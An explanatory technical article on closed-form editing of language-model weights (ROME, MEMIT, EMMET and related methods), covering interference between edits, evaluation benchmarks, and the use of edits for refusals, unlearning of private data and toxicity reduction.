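# How many targeted edits a neural network layer can hold

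## What an edit writes into a layer, and how edits interfere

Model editing techniques change what a trained neural network does by altering a small part of its weights (the numbers set during training) instead of retraining it. People use them to correct an outdated fact in a language model, make a chat model refuse certain requests, or stop an image generator from drawing a named person. A closed-form edit uses a formula, usually a least-squares one, to calculate a matrix of changes and adds it to the weights of one layer.

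A layer has a fixed size, and the same weights store every edit along with what the layer learned in training. One edit usually does little harm, but after ten thousand, many of the edits may no longer work and unrelated answers may have changed. How many edits a layer can hold depends on what each one writes into it, which takes a little linear algebra to explain.

### The feed-forward block as a store of pairs

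A weight matrix is a grid of numbers that turns one vector (an ordered list of numbers) into another. Each output number is a weighted sum of the input numbers, with the weights stored in one row of the grid. Edits interfere with each other because this map is linear, which means that the output for a sum of two inputs is the sum of their outputs, and an input at 60 percent strength gives an output at 60 percent strength.

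The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alternates two kinds of component. Attention moves information between the tokens (words or pieces of words) of a text. The feed-forward block, or MLP, then processes each token's vector separately. A first matrix W₁ widens the vector, a simple non-linear function f acts on each number, and a second matrix W₂ brings the result back to the original width:

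FF(x) = W₂ f(W₁ x)

The middle vector is typically four times as wide as the input, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

The idea that this block acts as a memory owes much to *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020). In the 16-layer model they studied, each block had 4,096 cells, each made up of a row of W₁ and the matching column of W₂. The row acts as a pattern detector, and when it responds, the block adds the column to its output in proportion to the response. Geva and colleagues sampled 160 detectors and asked graduate students to look for patterns in the 25 training snippets to which each one responded most. The students found at least one pattern for every detector, such as text that ends in a range of times. The layer's output usually combined many cells. A typical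 input activated between 10 and 50 percent of the cells in a layer, and in at least 68 percent of cases the word the layer ranked highest was not the top word of any single cell.

So a fact is probably not stored in one neuron, and an edit that rewrites a single column is likely to miss much of it. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) instead treats all of W₂ as the memory. In that paper and in later work on closed-form editing, the key is the full vector that enters W₂, which identifies the input an edit should act on. The value is the vector that W₂ should output for that key.

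The evidence in "Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" came from an experiment on GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 factual statements, the researchers garbled the subject's name and then restored one internal state at a time. Garbling lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a feed-forward output at the last token of the subject's name raised it by up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention there raised it by only 1.6. ROME, the paper's editing method, therefore takes its key at the last token of the subject. It averages the key over many short random lead-ins so that the edit does not depend on the words before the name.

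### The memory of 1972, and crosstalk

The idea that a matrix can store pairs is much older than the transformer. Anderson (1972), in *A Simple Neural Network Generating an Interactive Memory*, had brains in mind: two groups of neurons, with the strength of each connection changing in proportion to the product of the activity at its two ends. Kohonen (1972), in *Correlation Matrix Memories*, set out the same rule as matrix algebra. To store keys k₁, k₂, … with values v₁, v₂, …, add up one outer product per pair:

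M = Σᵢ vᵢ kᵢᵀ

The outer product v kᵀ is the grid whose entry in row a and column b is the a-th number of v times the b-th number of k. Reading the memory means multiplying it by a key. Suppose every key has length 1, so that kⱼ · kⱼ = 1. Then

M kⱼ = Σᵢ vᵢ (kᵢ · kⱼ) = vⱼ + Σ vᵢ (kᵢ · kⱼ), where the last sum runs over every i other than j.

The first term is the wanted value. The rest is what Kohonen called crosstalk, in which each of the other pairs adds its own value, scaled by the dot product of its key with the key used for recall. For keys of length 1, that dot product is the cosine similarity, or overlap. If all the keys are orthogonal (at right angles), every overlap is zero and recall is perfect. Anderson called his memory "interactive" because the traces mix in storage, and recall returns the right pattern plus a calculable amount of noise.

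For example, suppose the output has two numbers, and the model answers a request if the first is larger and refuses if the second is larger. A harmless request has key k₁ = (1, 0, 0) and value "answer", (1, 0). A dangerous one has key k₂ = (0, 1, 0) and value "refuse", (0, 1). The keys are orthogonal. The memory M has rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and it returns (1, 0) for the harmless key and (0, 1) for the dangerous one, as intended.

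If the dangerous request instead resembles the harmless one, its key could be k₂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0). This key still has length 1, but its overlap with k₁ is 0.6. The rows of M become (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0). The harmless key returns (1, 0.6), and the dangerous key returns (0.6, 1). Both decisions are still correct, but the gap between the right answer's score and the wrong one's has shrunk from 1 to 0.4.

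Adding a second refusal with key k₃ = (0.6, 0, 0.8), which also overlaps with k₁ by 0.6, makes the harmless key return (1, 1.2), so the model refuses a request it ought to answer. Neither refusal would have caused this alone. Because the two share a value, their effects on the harmless key add up. They also strengthen each other, so their own keys now return 1.36 for "refuse" and 0.6 for "answer". Kohonen noted that crosstalk can have the same sign as the recorded data or the opposite sign. Crosstalk accumulates in a long list of edits that all store "refuse", and a test of the refusals alone would miss the problem because every refusal would pass.

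More dimensions help, but a space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually orthogonal keys, so a memory that keeps taking new pairs must eventually store overlapping keys (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021, *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*). How much overlap it can tolerate depends on the test of correct recall. In *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026) work out this dependence exactly for random keys.

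Some overlap between keys is useful because it lets an edit work on prompts nobody listed. If a rewording of the dangerous request has a key that overlaps with k₂ by 0.9, it receives 90 percent of the refusal. *TANSAR* (Abdulla, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026), which proposes an editable memory attached to a language model, attributes both this carryover to paraphrases and the crosstalk to encoders that capture meaning, because they give related texts similar keys. An edit whose key was orthogonal to every other key would cause no crosstalk, but it would work only on its exact prompt.

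### Writing into a layer that already holds something

Unlike an empty M, a trained layer's matrix W already gives some output for every key, so adding v kᵀ would produce the old output plus the new value. The remedy is to add r kᵀ instead, where the residual r = v − W k is the difference between the new value and the old output. For a key of length 1, the new output is W k + r, which is exactly v. Schlag and colleagues use a version of this rule, the error-correcting "delta rule" of 1960, to let a network overwrite its own short-term memory while it processes a text.

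For any other input x, the same edit changes the output by

(W + r kᵀ) x − W x = r (k · x)

The disturbance is therefore the residual times the overlap. Even at the same key, an edit that requires a larger change disturbs neighbouring edits more. The least-squares formulas used in practice measure overlap in a way that protects the directions ordinary text uses most, but the disturbance is still the residual times the overlap.

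*MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that after whitening (a rescaling that removes the correlations between the components of the keys), a trained feed-forward block exactly equals a sum of outer products over a set of examples, the same form as the memory of 1972. The proof covers the gated blocks of current models, where the key is the product of two different projections of the input. However, the identity holds for any examples whose keys span the space, whether or not training stored anything about them. It therefore justifies the algebra but does not show that a particular fact is stored at a particular key. The better evidence for that is that edits made on this assumption mostly work.

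Their analysis of margins is more useful for planning edits. The margin is the score of the right answer minus the score of a competitor, and it splits into a signal term and a crosstalk term. In the toy case above, the margin of the harmless request fell from 1 to 0.4 to −0.2. Garcia and colleagues put a fact-storing block inside a small transformer and varied the block's width. The block alone returned every fact as soon as the smallest margin rose above zero. The full transformer returned fewer facts until the margin was well above zero, because attention gives the block a slightly noisy key. An edit whose margin is barely above zero on its own clean key is therefore likely to fail in ordinary text.

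An editing method therefore has three things to protect: the new edit, which has to work despite crosstalk from what the layer already stores; earlier edits; and everything else the layer does. Nobody has a list of keys for the third, so MEMIT, the method in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022), estimates the average statistics of ordinary keys from a sample of inputs. Earlier edits are easier to overlook. *Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?* (2024) describes the objective that ROME and MEMIT share as having one term for preserving old outputs and one for storing the new pairs. Earlier edits have no term of their own, so they are protected only if someone includes their keys.

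Whether that matters depends on whether the edits are made in a batch or in sequence. Batch editing computes one weight change for all the edits together, so the formula can account for how they overlap. Sequential editing applies them one at a time, or in small groups, to a model that earlier edits have already changed. In practice, many edits have to be sequential because the need for them arises over time, but some studies, including *Merging Methods for Multilingual Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2026), test only a single batch.

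The difference between making edits in one batch and making them one at a time can be large. With 10,000 edits to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, MEMIT in one batch scored 98.9 percent on the edits themselves, while ROME, one edit at a time, scored 50.2 percent and had begun to degrade by the 32nd edit. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of batching, because MEMIT also uses a different formula and spreads each edit over six layers. But *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that MEMIT too steadily lost neighbouring facts when run one fact at a time on the same model.

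### How researchers score an edited model

Four measures appear throughout the literature. The table applies them to an example edit from the MEMIT paper that makes a model output "baseball" as Michael Jordan's sport.

| Measure | What the tester asks | A good result |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | The prompt of the edit itself | Baseball |
| Generality | The same question in other words | Baseball |
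| Specificity | Which sport Kobe Bryant plays | Still basketball |
| General ability | Ordinary tasks unrelated to any edit, such as the MMLU knowledge test | About the score of the unedited model |

Papers also call generality "generalization" or "paraphrase success", and specificity "locality" or "neighborhood success".

Most of the published numbers come from two benchmarks. CounterFact, which Meng, Bau and colleagues built for ROME, has 21,919 records. Each contains a true statement, a false one to write in its place, rewordings, and prompts about similar subjects for which the model's answers should not change. ZsRE is a question-answering set in which each record has a factual question, a paraphrase and an unrelated question.

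CounterFact and ZsRE score edits differently. On CounterFact, an edit passes if the new answer has become more probable than the old one, even if the model would output a third answer. Unedited GPT-J passes 15.2 percent of the tests by that standard. ZsRE is stricter and requires the new answer to be the model's top choice.

ZsRE is too easy a test of side effects. Meng, Bau and colleagues warned in 2022 that its specificity score hardly registers damage, because its unrelated questions are drawn from a huge range of facts, while damage falls mostly on close neighbours. The equation for r (k · x) predicts this, since distant facts should have small overlaps with the edit. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) re-ran AlphaEdit, a method that confines changes to directions the existing keys leave unused, and made 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B in successive batches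 of 100. Specificity fell from 89.5 to 69.0 percent on CounterFact but went from 31.9 to 32.9 percent on ZsRE, so the edits would have looked harmless on ZsRE alone.

General ability needs separate tests because neither benchmark covers it. Suresh and Hariharan used six language tasks, including MMLU, and added BoolQ (yes-or-no questions), HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) and XSTest (checking refusals). Performance held steady up to about 3,000 edits and declined after about 5,000. Large-scale editing also weakened the models' refusal behaviour, although the edits concerned plain facts unrelated to refusing. This may be their most awkward finding for someone installing safety edits, since a model can pass tests of every edit on the list while losing safety training that the list doesn't cover.

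## Computing the weight change for one edit or for many

One example in the ROME paper is an edit that makes a language model place the Space Needle in Paris. Making this edit requires choosing a layer, reading the key for "Space Needle" there, finding a value that leads the model to "Paris", and solving for Δ, the matrix of changes to add to the weights. Only the search for the value is iterative. The other steps take a few runs of the model and some linear algebra.

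### Choosing the layer and reading the key

Causal tracing, the garbling experiment on GPT-2 XL, pointed to the middle layers, and Meng and colleagues made their ROME edits at layer 18. As a check, they tried edits at other layers and tokens. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject and carried over to paraphrases best at layer 18.

Causal tracing has proved a weak guide to where edits work best. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that the traced layers do not always give the best results. Based on its own tests, it edits layers 2 to 4 of GPT-J, where MEMIT had used layers 3 to 8. Many researchers now skip the tracing. *CounterMoral* (2026), which edits moral judgements, used the default layer in the EasyEdit software library. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) followed earlier work and edited layers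 4 to 8 of both Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B. For a model nobody has edited before, a small trial at several layers is probably more useful than a trace or a default.

ROME computes the key at the chosen layer by running the model on the subject's name after each of 20 random lead-ins, half of them 5 tokens long and half 10, and averaging the results. Without the lead-ins, ROME's overall score (the harmonic mean of efficacy, generality and specificity) fell from 89.2 to 86.1. An edit about a type of request may have no named subject, in which case someone must choose a phrase to use instead. *CounterMoral* used the last token of the phrase describing the action.

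These language models process text from left to right, so the key depends on the subject and the words before it, but not on those after it. "The Space Needle is in" and "The Space Needle was designed by" therefore have the same key, which causes problems when one subject needs several edits.

### Finding the value

The value has to be a vector that makes the rest of the network say "Paris". No formula gives it, because many non-linear layers lie between the edited block and the answer. ROME uses gradient descent, which adjusts the vector in small steps, each time in the direction that most reduces a loss. At each step the candidate vector replaces the block's output at the last token of "Space Needle", and the loss is

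average of −log P("Paris" | lead-in + prompt) + change in predictions after "Space Needle is a"

The second part is meant to keep the model from describing the subject as a different kind of thing, but it sometimes fails. After an edit crediting Microsoft with the video game Sonic Drift 2, GPT-2 XL described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office. The search leaves the weights unchanged and takes at most 20 steps in ROME and 25 in MEMIT.

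MEMIT also limits the size of the change its search can find. On GPT-J, the change can be at most three quarters as long as the hidden state it modifies, and on the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, at most three tenths. Keeping this residual small also limits the damage to the edit's neighbours.

This search takes most of the computing time. For 10,000 edits to GPT-J, Meng and colleagues needed 6.5 hours to find the values and 0.9 hours for the rest of MEMIT. The searches are independent, so they could run in parallel, although the original code ran them one by one.

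### The formula for one edit

With the key k and the residual r = v − W k in hand, what remains is to find a Δ for which Δk = r. Infinitely many matrices satisfy this. ROME takes the one that least changes the layer's outputs for ordinary keys:

minimise the average of ‖Δk₀‖² over ordinary keys k₀, subject to Δk = r

The average depends on the ordinary keys only through C, the average of the matrices k₀k₀ᵀ. C is usually called the covariance of the keys, although nobody subtracts the mean. It records how strongly ordinary text uses each direction. The method of Lagrange multipliers, the standard way to minimise something under a constraint, gives

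ΔC = Λkᵀ, and so Δ = Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

for some vector Λ. Putting this into Δk = r gives Λ = r / (kᵀC⁻¹k), and the update is

Δ = r (C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

This is still a single outer product, like r kᵀ in the simple memory. The factor C⁻¹ shifts the edit away from directions that ordinary text uses heavily, and the denominator is a scalar that makes the new output equal v exactly.

Suppose that keys have two components, that C = diag(4, 1), so ordinary text uses the first direction more than the second, and that the edit's key is k = (1, 1). Then C⁻¹k = (0.25, 1) and kᵀC⁻¹k = 1.25, and the update is

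Δ = r · (0.2, 0.8)

Without C, the weight change would be r · (0.5, 0.5). Both versions change the output for k by exactly r. But with C, the output changes by 0.2 r for an input along the common direction, (1, 0), and by 0.8 r for one along the rare direction, instead of by 0.5 r for each. Averaged over ordinary keys, the squared disturbance falls from 1.25 ‖r‖² to 0.8 ‖r‖².

The formula protects common behaviour by allowing more change to rare behaviour, and the sample used to compute C determines what counts as common. Meng and colleagues took 100,000 keys from Wikipedia text, using every token and not only names. A direction that seldom appears in encyclopedia articles gets little protection, even if it appears in every conversation with the deployed model. For a chat model, measuring C on chats would probably be better.

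The covariance also changes which keys count as overlapping. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, show that an edit at key kᵢ changes the output at another key kⱼ by its residual times

kᵢᵀC⁻¹kⱼ / kᵢᵀC⁻¹kᵢ

This is the ordinary overlap calculation after whitening, and its result can differ a good deal from the plain cosine. In the example, the key (1, −0.25) has a cosine of 0.51 with k, yet the edit does not change its output, because 0.2 − 0.8 × 0.25 = 0. The key (1, −1) is at right angles to k, but its output changes by −0.6 r. A check for conflicts in a list of edits should therefore compare the whitened keys.

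### The formula for many edits

Applying ROME's formula to each edit separately and adding the results would ignore how the edits overlap. MEMIT solves for all of them together. Let K be the matrix whose columns are the keys of the edits, and R the matrix whose columns are their residuals. MEMIT drops the demand that every edit be exact and minimises a weighted sum of two errors:

λ · (average of ‖Δk₀‖² over ordinary keys) + ‖ΔK − R‖²

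where ‖ΔK − R‖² adds up the squared shortfalls of all the edits. Setting the derivative to zero gives Δ(λC + KKᵀ) = RKᵀ, and therefore

Δ = R Kᵀ (λC + KKᵀ)⁻¹

The product RKᵀ is the sum of the outer products rᵢkᵢᵀ, which is what Kohonen's 1972 memory would store. Multiplying by the inverse corrects this sum for overlap. The KKᵀ term in the inverse accounts for overlaps among the edits, and the λC term accounts for their overlaps with ordinary text.

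λ sets how much ordinary text counts relative to the edits. KKᵀ is a sum with one term per edit, whereas C is an average, so the GPT-J setting of λ = 15,000 gives ordinary text the weight of 15,000 keys. A batch of 10,000 edits would make up two fifths of the total weight, and a batch of ten would make up less than 0.1%.

For a single edit, the formula reduces to ROME's with λ added to the denominator:

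Δ = r (C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (λ + kᵀC⁻¹k)

With λ = 1, the edit in the example becomes r · (0.11, 0.44). It moves the output only 56 percent of the way to the new value, and it disturbs every other input 44 percent less. A λ of 15,000 has a similar effect on real keys, which have thousands of components. Over ordinary keys, kᵀC⁻¹k averages exactly the number of components, which is 16,384 for GPT-J, so one layer would make about half of the requested change for a typical key.

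When Meng and colleagues increased λ on GPT-J, specificity rose steadily while efficacy and generality fell, as the formula implies, and the overall score peaked when λ was around 10,000. The best setting doesn't carry over between models. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) kept λ at 15,000 for GPT-J but used 4,000 for a LLaMA model. When Liu, Liu and Li (2026), in *BetaEdit*, doubled λ to 30,000 for a sequence of edits to Llama-3-8B, the weights changed less but fewer edits worked.

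### Exact and soft edits as one family

Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, showed that ROME and MEMIT pursue the same goal, with an exact constraint in ROME and a soft one in MEMIT. They then filled the gap between them with EMMET, which makes a whole batch of edits exact. The derivation is ROME's with one multiplier per edit, and it gives

Δ = R (KᵀC⁻¹K)⁻¹ KᵀC⁻¹

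The matrix KᵀC⁻¹K holds the whitened overlap of every pair of edits, and its inverse cancels the crosstalk between them. For a single edit, the formula reduces to ROME's.

The toy example of the refusals shows what the two corrections do. Suppose the layer stores only the harmless request, with key (1, 0, 0) and value "answer", and someone adds refusals at (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, 0, 0.8). Simply adding outer products makes the model refuse the harmless request. EMMET without a covariance (C equal to the identity matrix) makes both refusals return exactly (0, 1), but the harmless key returns (0.47, 0.88), so the model still refuses it. If C = diag(4, 1, 1), meaning that ordinary text often uses the direction of the harmless request, both refusals are still exact and the harmless key returns (0.78, 0.37), so the model answers it. C was needed to protect the harmless request because EMMET cancels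 crosstalk only among the edits, and the harmless request was not one of them.

The overlap matrix has an inverse only if no key is a linear combination of the others, so a layer can hold at most as many exact edits as its keys have components (6,400 in GPT-2 XL). The inverse becomes numerically unstable long before that limit, so Gupta and colleagues added 0.1 to each diagonal entry of the matrix.

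That small addition makes EMMET a soft method too. The stabilised formula can be rearranged into MEMIT's, with λ equal to a tenth of the weight EMMET puts on C. This explains much of what Gupta and colleagues found. EMMET and MEMIT performed almost identically on three models in batches of up to 10,000, which is more edits than GPT-2 XL could store exactly. EMMET also needed a larger weight on C than MEMIT to reach the same peak score, whereas in an exact method that weight would cancel out.

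Gupta and colleagues hoped that exact edits would preserve the model's other abilities, but both methods degraded Llama-2-7B about equally on four language tasks. They suggest that exactness helps little because the key is an average over several phrasings. They may be right, but their experiment compared two strengths of one soft method, so it can't show whether they are.

Single edits give a cleaner comparison because ROME is exact for them. Gupta and colleagues made 1,000 single edits, each in one layer of an unedited model. On GPT-J, the two methods performed almost equally. On Llama-2-7B, ROME did better on paraphrases (96.7 against 91.7 percent) and MEMIT did better on neighbouring facts (82.8 against 80.8 percent). One would expect this trade-off from the λ in MEMIT's denominator.

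*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* covers the whole family of methods with one objective, which weights the new pairs by λ₁ and the old ones by λ₂. Only the ratio λ₂/λ₁ matters, and it has the same role as MEMIT's λ. The edits become exact as the ratio approaches zero, as in ROME and EMMET. As it grows without limit, the formula becomes AlphaEdit's, which makes changes only in unused directions.

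### Several layers, and the 10,000-edit experiment

MEMIT divides each edit among several layers. Each block adds its output to a running total, so several small contributions can add up to the same change as one large one, and smaller weight changes tend to be more robust. MEMIT searches for the value at the last of the chosen layers. On GPT-J, layer 3 then makes a sixth of the required change for every edit. The program reruns the model to measure what remains, layer 4 makes a fifth of that, and so on until layer 8 makes all of the remaining change. The program has to rerun the model because a change in one layer alters the keys of the layers above it. The formula is therefore optimal for each layer in turn, but not for all six together.

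Whether spreading edits over several layers helps depends on the model and the batch size. When Gupta and colleagues ran MEMIT on a single layer, it still made successful batches of 4,096 edits on GPT-J, 1,024 on GPT-2 XL and 256 on Llama-2-7B. With larger batches, spreading the edits improved results on the two GPT models but not on Llama-2-7B. Gupta and colleagues warn that GPT-J is unusually easy to edit, which matters because many early results come from it.

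In their original experiment of 2022, Meng and colleagues inserted between 1 and 10,000 false facts from CounterFact, at 17 batch sizes. Earlier editing studies had mostly stopped at a few dozen. These are the results at 10,000, in percent:

| Model | Efficacy | Generality | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, unedited | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |
| GPT-J, fine-tuning one layer | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 |
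| GPT-NeoX, unedited | 16.8 | 18.3 | 81.6 |
| GPT-NeoX, MEMIT | 97.2 | 82.2 | 70.8 |

Fine-tuning, or further training on the new facts, stored slightly more of them but made the model's text highly repetitive. Text from the model edited with MEMIT stayed about as varied as before. On the stricter ZsRE test, MEMIT stored 96.7 percent of 10,000 true facts.

The experiment showed that 10,000 edits could be made in one batch, though specificity fell by about ten points in both models. Its tests of side effects covered neighbouring facts and text quality but not general ability, so the edited models may have been damaged in other ways. Liu and colleagues have since tested general ability in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*. On Llama-3-8B, a batch of 10,000 edits still worked, and the model could still classify the sentiment of sentences. The same methods failed after about 2,000 edits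 when applied in sequence.

### Two edits with the same subject

CounterFact has 20,391 different subjects in 21,919 records, so these results provide little evidence about lists that often repeat the same subject. Meng and colleagues removed direct contradictions, such as two different sports for Michael Jordan. But a new sport and a new birthplace for the same person still interfere with each other inside the layer, even though the two facts are compatible.

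The prompts "John Smith plays" and "John Smith comes from" give the same key, but the two edits require different values, and a matrix returns only one output per key. EMMET's exact formula then has no solution, while MEMIT's formula moves the output towards the average of the two values. With ten such edits, each value makes up a tenth of the average.

Dong, Shen and Xia (2025), in *MEMIT-Merge*, measured the effect with 100 facts from Wikidata, each about a different property. In one version every fact was about "John Smith", and in the other each had its own name. With different names, MEMIT stored 99 or 100 percent of the facts in a batch of 100 on all four models tested. With one name, the success rate dropped sharply at a batch of two, was below 50 percent at ten, and was between 27 and 38 percent at 100. Specificity was still close to perfect because failed edits don't disturb anything,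 so a high specificity score is a good sign only if efficacy is high too.

This can happen even when the keys aren't identical. In the wording "The name of the father of John Smith is", the property comes before the name, so the keys for different properties differ somewhat. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the average distance between them was 10.5, compared with 0 for "John Smith's father is" and about 26 for different people. Dong and colleagues found that success fell as the keys got closer together. Putting the property first in an edit's prompt should therefore reduce the conflict, though the edit may then work less well on prompts that put the name first.

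Their remedy, MEMIT-Merge, groups the edits that share a subject and searches for one value that makes all the answers likely. Such a value can exist because the model processes the rest of the question at later tokens, where attention can pick out the relevant part of the value. Dong and colleagues report success rates above 90 percent at batch sizes where MEMIT's had dropped to around 50. Merging avoids averaging separate values for the same subject, but one vector still has to encode every answer, and at 100 facts about one person it worked for only 51 to 71 percent of them.

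Safety edits that share a key conflict when they need different values. Ten edits that all refuse requests about the same toxin share a key, but they can also share a value, so they reinforce one another. It is harder to make the model refuse to explain how to produce a toxin while still explaining first aid for exposure to it. If both questions begin with the toxin's name, the key at that name is the same for both, and no choice of λ or C can separate them.

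## Turning a safety requirement into a list of edits

An editing formula needs keys and values, but safety requirements are usually written as sentences, such as "never give out this person's phone number" or "refuse to help anyone make a toxin". Someone first has to choose the prompts that represent the requirement and the output each should produce. These choices determine how long the list of edits is. They also affect how much the edits interfere with each other, because safety edits tend to share the same target output.

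### What a safety edit stores

Most published safety edits remove a private fact, make the model refuse a class of request, or suppress toxic text. To remove a fact, the editor has to choose a replacement output, because a matrix returns some output for every key. *Private Memorization Editing* (Ruzzetti, Xompero and colleagues, 2025) replaced memorised email addresses with the dummy address mail@domain.com. *ZeroUnlearn* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) redirected the model to a neutral output such as its end-of-text marker. *Editing as Unlearning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used variants of "I don't know". Researchers call this kind of removal unlearning, although it overwrites an answer and may leave traces of it elsewhere in the network.

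Ruzzetti and colleagues used MEMIT's batch formula but took each key from a different position, the last token of the passage that preceded the private data in training. They chose this position because attackers extract more private data by prompting a model with that passage than by asking about the data's owner. The method edits every layer, in proportion to how much each contributes to the model's output. On GPT-J and two smaller models, it reduced leaks, in some configurations to zero.

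In *LUNAR*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) add one fixed vector to a layer's output on every prompt the model should forget. The vector is the average output on questions the model already declines, minus the average output on the prompts to forget. They derive a least-squares formula for the new weights, but in practice they train the layer because they think inverting the matrix takes too much computation.

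Some methods make a model refuse more without a list of edits. The method in *Turning the Spell Around* (2025) adds α s w̄ᵀ to a weight matrix, where s is the direction associated with refusal, w̄ is the average row of the matrix and α sets the strength. The key is w̄ rather than a vector computed from a particular request, so the edit pushes the average input towards refusal. It raised refusal of harmful prompts while compliance with benign ones stayed high. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) targets narrower categories, such as sexual content or unqualified legal advice. It finds the small part of the network that matters for refusing and changes weights only there.

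### How many pairs one requirement needs

A second name for the subject needs an extra pair, as does a translation or a description that avoids the name. Rewordings that change only what comes after the subject don't need one, because the key stays the same. For example, a rule against helping to make any of 20 toxins needs 480 pairs if each toxin has three names in each of eight languages. Adding two descriptions of each toxin in every language, such as "the poison in castor beans", brings the total to 800.

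Overlap between keys will cover some of these without a separate edit, but relying on it is risky. Li and colleagues made 40 edits to Llama2-7B, then had GPT-4 rephrase the questions. They scored answers by Rouge1, which here measures how much of the correct answer's wording the model still produces. Rephrasing raised the score on the forgotten facts from 0.08 to 0.14 with AlphaEdit, and from 0.28 to 0.46 with WISE, which keeps edits in a separate copy of some weights. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) also cites evidence that rephrased queries can recover facts deleted with ROME and MEMIT, and that the facts remain accessible in the model's hidden states.

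A single piece of private data may also need several edits. Ruzzetti and colleagues collected 3,333 email addresses, 4,503 phone numbers and 4,550 URLs from the training data of their models. They attacked the email addresses with the preceding passage, at three lengths, and with four questions that named the owner. An edit made at the end of the passage may not work for a question about the owner, because the two prompts can have quite different keys.

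Covering other languages is harder still. Liang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, tried to extend a model's English safety behaviour to other languages with one least-squares edit. They located "safety neurons", which respond differently to harmful and harmless prompts, and computed a weight change that makes harmful prompts in other languages produce the same pattern as harmful English prompts, with a penalty for changing the response to harmless prompts. The table gives the number of unsafe replies to 313 harmful prompts.

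| Language | Qwen2.5-3B, before | After | Llama-3.2-3B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61 | 14 | 6 → see note | — |

Note: on Llama-3.2-3B, unsafe replies in English went from 6 to 4, too small a change to tell much. The other languages varied more:

| Language | Qwen2.5-3B, before | After | Llama-3.2-3B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 64 | 4 | 9 | 3 |
| Hebrew | 100 | 41 | 39 | 46 |
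| Bengali | 157 | 112 | 110 | 65 |

Languages with little training data shared fewer safety neurons with English and with one another. A list in English alone would probably leave the largest gaps in those languages, where the unedited models were often the least safe.

### Removing a direction instead of storing a pair

Toxic text has no subject to serve as a key, and nobody could list every prompt that leads to it. Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO*, avoid the list by removing whole directions from a layer's output. Their method, ProFS, starts from pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences and subtracts the model's internal vectors for one from those for the other. It then takes out the part of each difference that lies along the average non-toxic vector, which mostly reflects common words. A singular value decomposition, which finds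 the directions that account for most of the remaining difference, supplies the columns of V. The edit is

W → (I − VVᵀ) W

The new matrix's output has no component along V for any key. Paraphrases and aliases therefore need no extra edits, but the output also loses those directions on harmless text. The edit removed 2 of 1,024 output dimensions per edited layer in GPT-2 medium and 10 of 4,096 in models with 6 to 7 billion parameters.

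With 500 sentence pairs, ProFS reduced GPT-2's toxicity score on provocative prompts from 48.0 to 26.8 percent. Preference training with 2,000 pairs reduced it to 36.4 percent. ProFS also raised perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts ordinary text better, from 29.7 to 32.5. When Uppaal and colleagues skipped the step that protects common words, perplexity rose to 94.9 and the model wrote nonsense. The number of dimensions an edit removes is therefore only a rough measure of how much it harms the model, since one important direction can matter more than several minor ones.

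A later edit of this kind can also partly undo an earlier one. Suppose the first edit removes v₁ = (1, 0) and the second removes v₂ = (0.6, 0.8). The first leaves an output of (0, 1) unchanged, since it has no component along v₁. The second turns it into (−0.48, 0.36), which does have a component along v₁. To avoid this, one can collect the directions from all the edits, find one orthonormal basis for them and project once. Forty behaviours with ten separate directions each would then take up to 400 of 4,096 dimensions.

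ZeroUnlearn applies a similar projection to individual facts. Its closed-form version forces the layer's output away from the old output of every forgotten fact. This uses at most one output dimension per fact, so forgetting 1,000 facts could use almost a third of the 3,072 output dimensions in a Llama-3.2-3B layer. Lin and colleagues used this version for sets of 50 facts and switched to gradient descent on an additive update for 1,000.

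On 1,000 CounterFact records, the gradient version reduced the average probability of the old answer from 22.1 percent to zero, and from 19.6 to 5.1 percent on paraphrases. Accuracy on neighbouring facts fell by two fifths, from 20.6 to 12.4 percent. Perplexity rose only from 12.9 to 13.1, so a team that checked only perplexity would have missed that loss.

### Forty refusals that broke a model

Li and colleagues found that editing a few dozen refusals into a model was not easy, even though MEMIT stored 10,000 false facts in GPT-J. They edited Llama2-7B to decline 40 factual questions and tested it on other facts it should have kept. Its Rouge1 score before editing was 0.82.

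| Method | Forgotten facts (lower is better) | Other facts (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| MEMIT | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| WISE | 0.28 | 0.76 |

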